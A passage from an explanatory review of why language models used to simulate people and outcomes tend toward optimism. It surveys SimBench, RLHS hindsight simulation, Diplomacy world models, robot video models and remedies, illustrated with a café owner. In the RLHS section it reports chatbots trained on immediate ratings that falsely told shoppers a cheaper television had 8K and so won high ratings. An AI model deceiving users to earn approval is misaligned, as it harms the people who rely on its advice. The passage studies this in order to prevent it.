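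Excessive engagement could explain both these results and the matchmaking study's finding that simulated parents resisted too little. A parent who writes "Busy" is trying to end the conversation, whereas a user who disputes a point about black holes is engaging with it further. Simulators that are too engaged would try to end conversations less often and dispute points more often. Consistent with this, Luna seldom left a message unanswered, though the prompt allowed it.

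Huang's study also has a single author and relies on labels from models. The model judge missed more than half of the disagreements in a separate public dataset, and some cases where real users repeated their request. Real users do this more tersely than simulated ones, so the true difference in how often the two groups push back may be smaller than the study found.

### Simulators before and after tuning

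Comparisons between base and tuned models do exist for simulated people, though they measure accuracy and not whether the errors are favorable. The broadest is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including moral dilemmas, gambles and opinion polls. A model has to predict what share of a group picks each option. Its score compares its error with that of a guess that gives every option the same share. In the simplest form,

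$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's, $U$ the equal guess, and TVD (total variation distance) the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If 80% of people would divert a runaway train and a model predicts 95%, its error is 15 points. The equal guess of 50% is off by 30, so the model scores 50.

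Large tuned models did better than their base versions:

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Tuning often hurt the predictions of smaller models. It helped on questions where most people agree but hurt on questions that divide people, because tuned models put too much weight on one answer.

As with story endings, exaggerating the common answer is different from favouring the pleasant one. If 60% of the café's customers would turn down a loyalty card and a tuned model predicts that 90% would, its prediction is 30 points too unfavourable. Simulating only the most likely reply exaggerates even more, because it shows every customer turning the card down.

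*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training consistently made models worse at matching human behavior across model families and sizes, and that the loss was larger in newer generations. The conflict with SimBench may come partly from how Hu and colleagues collected the answers. They had tuned models state percentages in words, which worked best for those models, but read base models' percentages from the probabilities of the first token. Their comparison therefore reflects a difference in method as well as in training.

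In the bargaining and persuasion games where base models predicted people better overall, Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models did better in the first round but lost this advantage as the players built up a history with each other. If negotiations with a landlord resemble these games, a tuned model may predict his first reply to a polite request more accurately than his fourth reply in a dispute about repairs.

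*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares ways of making tuned models respond more like people. Models trained directly to imitate human responses became harder to tell apart from people, and their answers moved closer to human answers in length and variety. Prompting had smaller and less consistent effects, as did DPO that treated human responses as preferable to the model's own.

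Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether more realistic simulated users produce better assistants. They trained one assistant in conversation with a model told to act as a user, and another with a model trained on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the original, untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the second 58% of the time. Making the role-playing model larger didn't help. Both simulated users started from the same tuned Qwen model, so post-training hadn't prevented it from becoming a more useful imitation of people, but it needed further training on real messages to do so.

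## Using a model's imagined consequences to judge advice and plans

People who rate a chatbot's advice right after reading it have to guess how well it will work, and the advice itself influences that guess. A chatbot can therefore earn good ratings by making people hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what happens after the advice is given and the evaluator sees the result before rating the advice.

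### Rating advice after the outcome

Their main test is an online shop. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose between options A, B and C without seeing their features. The shop's chatbot has the full details. A costs \$1,860 and has 8K, C costs \$1,438 and has 8K, and B costs \$1,010 with no resolution specified. Training then works like this:

1. The customer asks which options have 8K, and the chatbot answers.
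2. The customer buys one of the three or leaves.
3. A buyer learns whether the television has 8K.
4. The customer compares this visit with a visit to another shop and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that customers picked.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3. A chatbot trained that way learned to claim that B was the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with step 3 recommended C.

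Llama 3.1 70B, a chat-tuned model from Meta, played the customers and simulated the outcomes, and smaller Llama models played the chatbot. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real value to the customer:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{no purchase}\\ -1 & \text{the item lacks the feature}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable item}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

C therefore scores 1 and A about 0.77. The table gives averages for Llama 2 7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

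| Training | Rating | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed, though nearly all of them were delighted with the service.

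Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Right after deciding, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 on average and the hindsight-trained one 3.69. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the averages were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the hindsight-trained one. The regret rates, based on whether buyers would return the item, were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

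#### A fact or an invention?

In this shop, step 3 requires very little simulation. The experimenters listed a price and eight features for every product in a table, so the simulating model can look up whether a television has 8K. It might misread the table, but it doesn't have to invent anything. The study's restaurants and online courses work the same way. The experiments give good evidence that people judge advice better once they know the relevant facts, but they don't test whether a model can imagine a café's first year.

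Hindsight about the chosen option can also fail to reveal a better one. In one failure case, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommends one for \$950 as the only suitable model, although another suitable one costs \$770. The customer buys it, finds that its racks adjust and has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, which reveals the details of every option, but nobody can give the café owner a full account of the businesses she didn't start.

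Liang and colleagues argue that the method should still work when the outcomes come from an imperfect model. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so flattering words from the chatbot can't change its errors. However, the advice still affects what the user does, and the simulator may overrate some actions more than others. Let $\pi(a\mid m)$ be the chance that the user takes action $a$ after advice $m$, $V(a)$ the action's real value and $\varepsilon(a)$ the simulator's error. The average reward for the advice is then

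$$R(m)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m)\,\big[V(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big]$$

If the simulator's error is the same for every action, it doesn't change how the actions rank. But if the simulator overrates opening a café more than putting the money in a savings account, training will reward advice that pushes people into opening cafés.

### When optimism changes the choice

The café owner faces the same problem when she uses a model to compare two plans. Suppose plan A is to open now and ask the landlord for a lower rent, and plan B is to start with a market stall. The table shows their true success rates and three kinds of optimistic estimate. All figures are invented percentages.

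| | Plan A | Plan B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| 20 points added to both | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Both failure rates halved | 70 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| Only A's failure rate halved | 70 | 55 | −15 |

Adding 20 points to both estimates keeps B ahead by the same margin, so it does no harm if she is going to follow one of the plans anyway. But she may have decided to keep her savings in the bank unless a plan has at least a 50% chance. A would then pass, even though its true chance of success is below 50%.

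Halving both failure rates also keeps B ahead, but it makes the difference harder to detect. If she ran 100 independent rollouts of each plan, a simulator with the true rates would rank them wrongly about 2% of the time, compared with about 11% for one that halved both rates.

Halving only A's failure rate makes the worse plan look better. This could easily happen because A depends on the landlord's goodwill and B mostly doesn't. In Chen's matchmaking study, the simulated parents' excess interest was greatest for those who never bought, and much larger after a sales pitch than after a neutral question. A simulator with that bias would favor plans that involve asking people for things.

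### Plans that succeed only inside the model

The strategy game Diplomacy offers a way to check imagined plans against real results. Seven players compete for supply centers on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. A rules engine can work out the exact result of any set of orders, including ones that nobody has played.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 starting positions. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, played one country for ten phases against six opponents that it also controlled. A game counted as a success if the country finished with at least as many supply centers as it started with. In the real engine, 65.0% of games succeeded.

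Ni and colleagues then replaced the engine with a language model, which predicted the board after each phase. DipNet chose its next orders based on the predicted board. The model received only the tested country's orders in one version of the test and every country's orders in the other. Afterward, the researchers replayed the tested country's orders in the real engine, where the opponents responded to the real board. The table gives the percentage of successful games.

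| | Own orders only: in the model | Own orders only: replayed | All orders: in the model | All orders: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.8 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.0 | 38.0 | 18.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 |

When the opponents' orders were unknown, plans succeeded in about 83% of the games that three of the models simulated, but only about 41% of the same plans worked in the game engine.

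The fall from 83% to 41% exaggerates the optimism. During the replay, DipNet couldn't change its orders when the real board turned out differently, and an order for an army that wasn't where the plan expected had no effect. Even the Qwen plans made with everyone's orders succeeded only 51% of the time on replay. A fairer measure is the gap between the 83% success rate inside the model and the 65% that DipNet achieved in the engine. By that measure, three models were about 18 points too optimistic and GPT-6 Luna was 4 points too pessimistic. A board that broke the rules counted as a failure, which may have lowered Luna's figure.

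#### Optimism or misprediction?

Poor prediction of the opponents explains this result better than a general preference for good news. When the models were given everyone's orders, imagined success was below 65% for every model. A model has less room for optimism when it knows all the orders, so this doesn't rule out such a preference, but it shows that the inflation depends on what the model assumes about the other players.

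Chat tuning also seems an unlikely cause. All three models overstated success by nearly the same amount, although Ni and colleagues had trained the two Qwen models further on 20,000 board changes from human games and GPT-6 Sol worked from a prompt alone. In a related experiment, 72.5% of the games imagined by a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on 320,000 board changes were successes, compared with 62.9% in the engine. That gap of about 10 points suggests that optimism shrinks as prediction improves, although the starting positions were different.

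A model could overstate success by predicting too little change. If it can't predict where an attack will come from, it may predict no attack, and a country that nobody attacks keeps its supply centers. Qwen3 8B scored 84.3 on a measure of how many units it placed correctly without seeing the opponents' orders, barely above the 81.5 for assuming that the board never changes. Counting the predicted gains and losses of all seven countries would help distinguish this problem from a bias toward the player. A biased model should overrate the player's country at the others' expense, while a model that predicts too little change should predict too few gains and losses for every country.

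A simulated first year for the café could look good for the same reason. Even a model with no tilt toward happy endings could leave out a competitor that opens across the street.

Looking further ahead may not help. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight gets closer to the full value of advice as it covers more steps, but their proof assumes the simulated steps are accurate. In Diplomacy, Qwen3 8B scored 86.5 on the fifth step when it was given the correct board at each step, and 55.4 when it built on its own predictions. It was not given the opponents' orders in either case.

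#### The best-looking plan

The estimate for the highest-rated plan will be too high on average, even if the simulator's estimates as a whole are not. For example, if ten plans each have a 50% chance of success and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 65%, because the highest-rated plan is usually one that the simulator overrated.

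Ni and colleagues had a model choose among up to 32 sets of orders proposed by DipNet. When the model couldn't see the opponents' orders, its predicted gain in supply centers rose with the number of options, but the real gain didn't. When it could see everyone's orders, more options did lead to better results. Asking a model for twenty ideas and following the one it rates highest therefore risks choosing an idea whose benefits it has overestimated.

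### A success prior without chat tuning

Training data can also bias a model toward predicting success, even when the model has nothing to do with chat. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate a video of the result of a robot's action. They altered the actions so that the robot should fail, for example by weakening its grip or making it let go too early, but many models still showed it succeeding.

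Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias and define it as the chance that the predicted video shows success when the real action would fail. They suspect it comes from robot training data, in which people mostly record successful demonstrations and filter out the failures. A model trained on such data can learn what usually happens in a scene and give too little weight to the robot's actions.

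The table shows scores out of 100 for two sizes of DreamDojo, a robot video model, before and after further training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot, nearly all of which were successful.

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| 2 billion parameters, after | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 18.0 | 12.8 |
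| 14 billion parameters, after | 92.0 | 12.8 |

In the smaller model, the demonstrations greatly improved performance on ordinary tasks and halved the share of failures it showed correctly. This fits the explanation, but part of the drop may be because a model that completes only 14% of ordinary tasks will often show a failure whatever the action is. In the larger model, the extra training made no difference to the failure score, which was already very low.

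The larger model's results also cast some doubt on the score. Before the extra training, it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, yet it supposedly turned 87% of failures into successes. The difference in tasks may explain some of this gap. But the score also depends on whether the video for the altered action still resembles the video for the original one, so a model that ignores the alteration could count as optimistic even if neither video shows a clear success.

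Written advice may have a similar imbalance, because people whose cafés survived probably write more guides to opening one than people whose cafés closed. A base model could then learn to expect success before any chat tuning. This would fit the finding that a base Qwen model approved as many weak research proposals as its tuned version.

### When several models agree

A cautious person might ask six models about the café and trust the answer if they agree. This protects her from mistakes that only one model makes, but not from a shared error that pushes all six answers in the same direction.

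Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured shared error in simulated survey answers. Six models from four families answered 60 questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the results with real surveys. Each error, the gap between one simulator's estimate and the real figure for an answer option in one country, splits into three parts:

$$\text{error}=u+v+w$$

The part $u$ of the error is common to all six simulators and all 12 countries, $v$ is common to the simulators but varies by country, and $w$ is specific to a single simulator. Together, $u$ and $v$ made up 58% of the variance in the errors, and $u$ accounted for about 65% of that shared variance.

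An error that is the same everywhere cancels when a researcher compares two countries, just as adding 20 points to both plans leaves B's lead unchanged. But this reduced the average error only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points, because the other two parts of the error remained.

Disagreement between the models still helped somewhat to identify bad estimates. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 for estimates of differences between countries, but only 0.71 for estimates of the level of support in one country. Even after Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining ones with a clear verdict were wrong by more than ten points, down from 63.7%.

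Human data from other countries did more to correct the levels. Zerhoudi took each question's average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Using errors from unrelated questions instead raised it to 0.246, so the improvement depended on using errors from the same question.

These errors concern opinions and could go in either direction, so the 58% doesn't measure shared optimism. Some of it may also reflect shared ignorance, since six models that each split their answers equally among the options would make identical errors. In a smaller analysis that comes closer to measuring optimism, models simulated people deciding whether to donate to charity, and all of them overstated people's engagement. The café owner's six models could likewise agree that her landlord will cooperate only because they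 all make landlords too cooperative.

### Remedies

#### Using a base model

Even if chat tuning caused the optimism, a base model would not necessarily predict better. Base models predicted people better than tuned models in Shapira's multi-round games, but larger tuned models did better in SimBench. Base models can also be too grim, as the excess of conflict in Olmo's *New Yorker* continuations suggests.

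A base model is more useful for comparison with the tuned model than as a replacement for it, because it still has any errors that were present before tuning, whether they come from text that overrepresents success or from poor prediction of other people. If the models rank the two plans differently, the owner has a reason to distrust both rankings. Agreement wouldn't prove much, since both models learned from the same text.

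#### Stating the base rate

Giving the model the real success rate removed the tilt in OptimismBench, but the owner still has to adjust that rate to her particular café. One approach is to ask the model about a typical café as well and correct its answer by the error it makes there. In terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, this gives

$$\text{odds}_{\text{corrected}}=\text{odds}_{\text{model}}(\text{hers})\times\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{real}}(\text{typical})}{\text{odds}_{\text{model}}(\text{typical})}$$

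Suppose the model gives a typical café an 80% chance of surviving when the real rate is 60%, and gives hers 70%. The corrected odds are $2.33\times1.5/4\approx0.88$, or a chance of about 47%. Like Zerhoudi's correction, which is much the same, this works only if the model's error for her café is similar to its error for a typical one. The error could easily be different for a café already in trouble.

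#### Sampling many outcomes

Running many rollouts is better than relying on the single most likely story, which may hide a substantial risk of failure. But more rollouts reduce only the random part of the error. If $b$ is the simulator's bias and $p$ its chance of producing a success, the average squared error after $n$ independent rollouts is

$$b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If a plan's true success rate is 55% and its simulated rate is 75%, the typical error is about 24 points with ten rollouts and 20 points with a thousand, and further rollouts barely reduce it. In Zerhoudi's analysis of questions with ordered answers, random variation accounted for at most 9% of any simulator's squared error, so more sampling would have made little difference.

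The rollouts also need to differ in ways that matter, such as how the landlord replies. Ni and colleagues recommend considering a range of actions by the other players. When they asked GPT-6 Sol to write down the opponents' orders before predicting the board, it got the whole board right 11.9% of the time, up from 7.5%.

#### Checking against real results

Real results can correct errors that the models share. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to use a few real results efficiently. They trained one model to propose better ways to train other language models. A typical training run produces 25,600 proposals, and testing them all would take an estimated 1.15 million hours of computing on advanced chips. A second model therefore predicted each proposal's benefit, starting from the records of 100 real experiments.

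Training on predicted benefits favors proposals that the predictor overrates, much as picking the highest of ten estimates favors one that is too high. Lin and colleagues therefore tested some of the top-rated proposals at regular intervals and added the measured results to the predictor's records, which reduced the overestimation. When they left the records unchanged, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

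A company whose assistant advises thousands of people could do something similar by finding out what happened to those who followed its highest-rated advice, including those who failed. If only the owners of surviving cafés replied, the records would have the same gap as the robot demonstrations, and the simulator would become more optimistic. The café owner can't repeat her first year, but she can easily test parts of a plan. For example, she could ask the landlord about the rent before signing anything and use the real reply instead of an imagined one.

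#### Using an accurate simulator well

Even a perfect simulator doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let AI agents try out moves in an exact copy of their environment before making them. The tasks included puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. On average, most models outside OpenAI's GPT-5 family did worse with the copy than without it.

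Some agents hardly ever used simulation. Others simulated only one possible future or trusted their own reasoning over the simulation's results. Newer models may use simulation better. A person reading a simulation of her own café's future could make the same mistakes, especially if she is already attached to the building.
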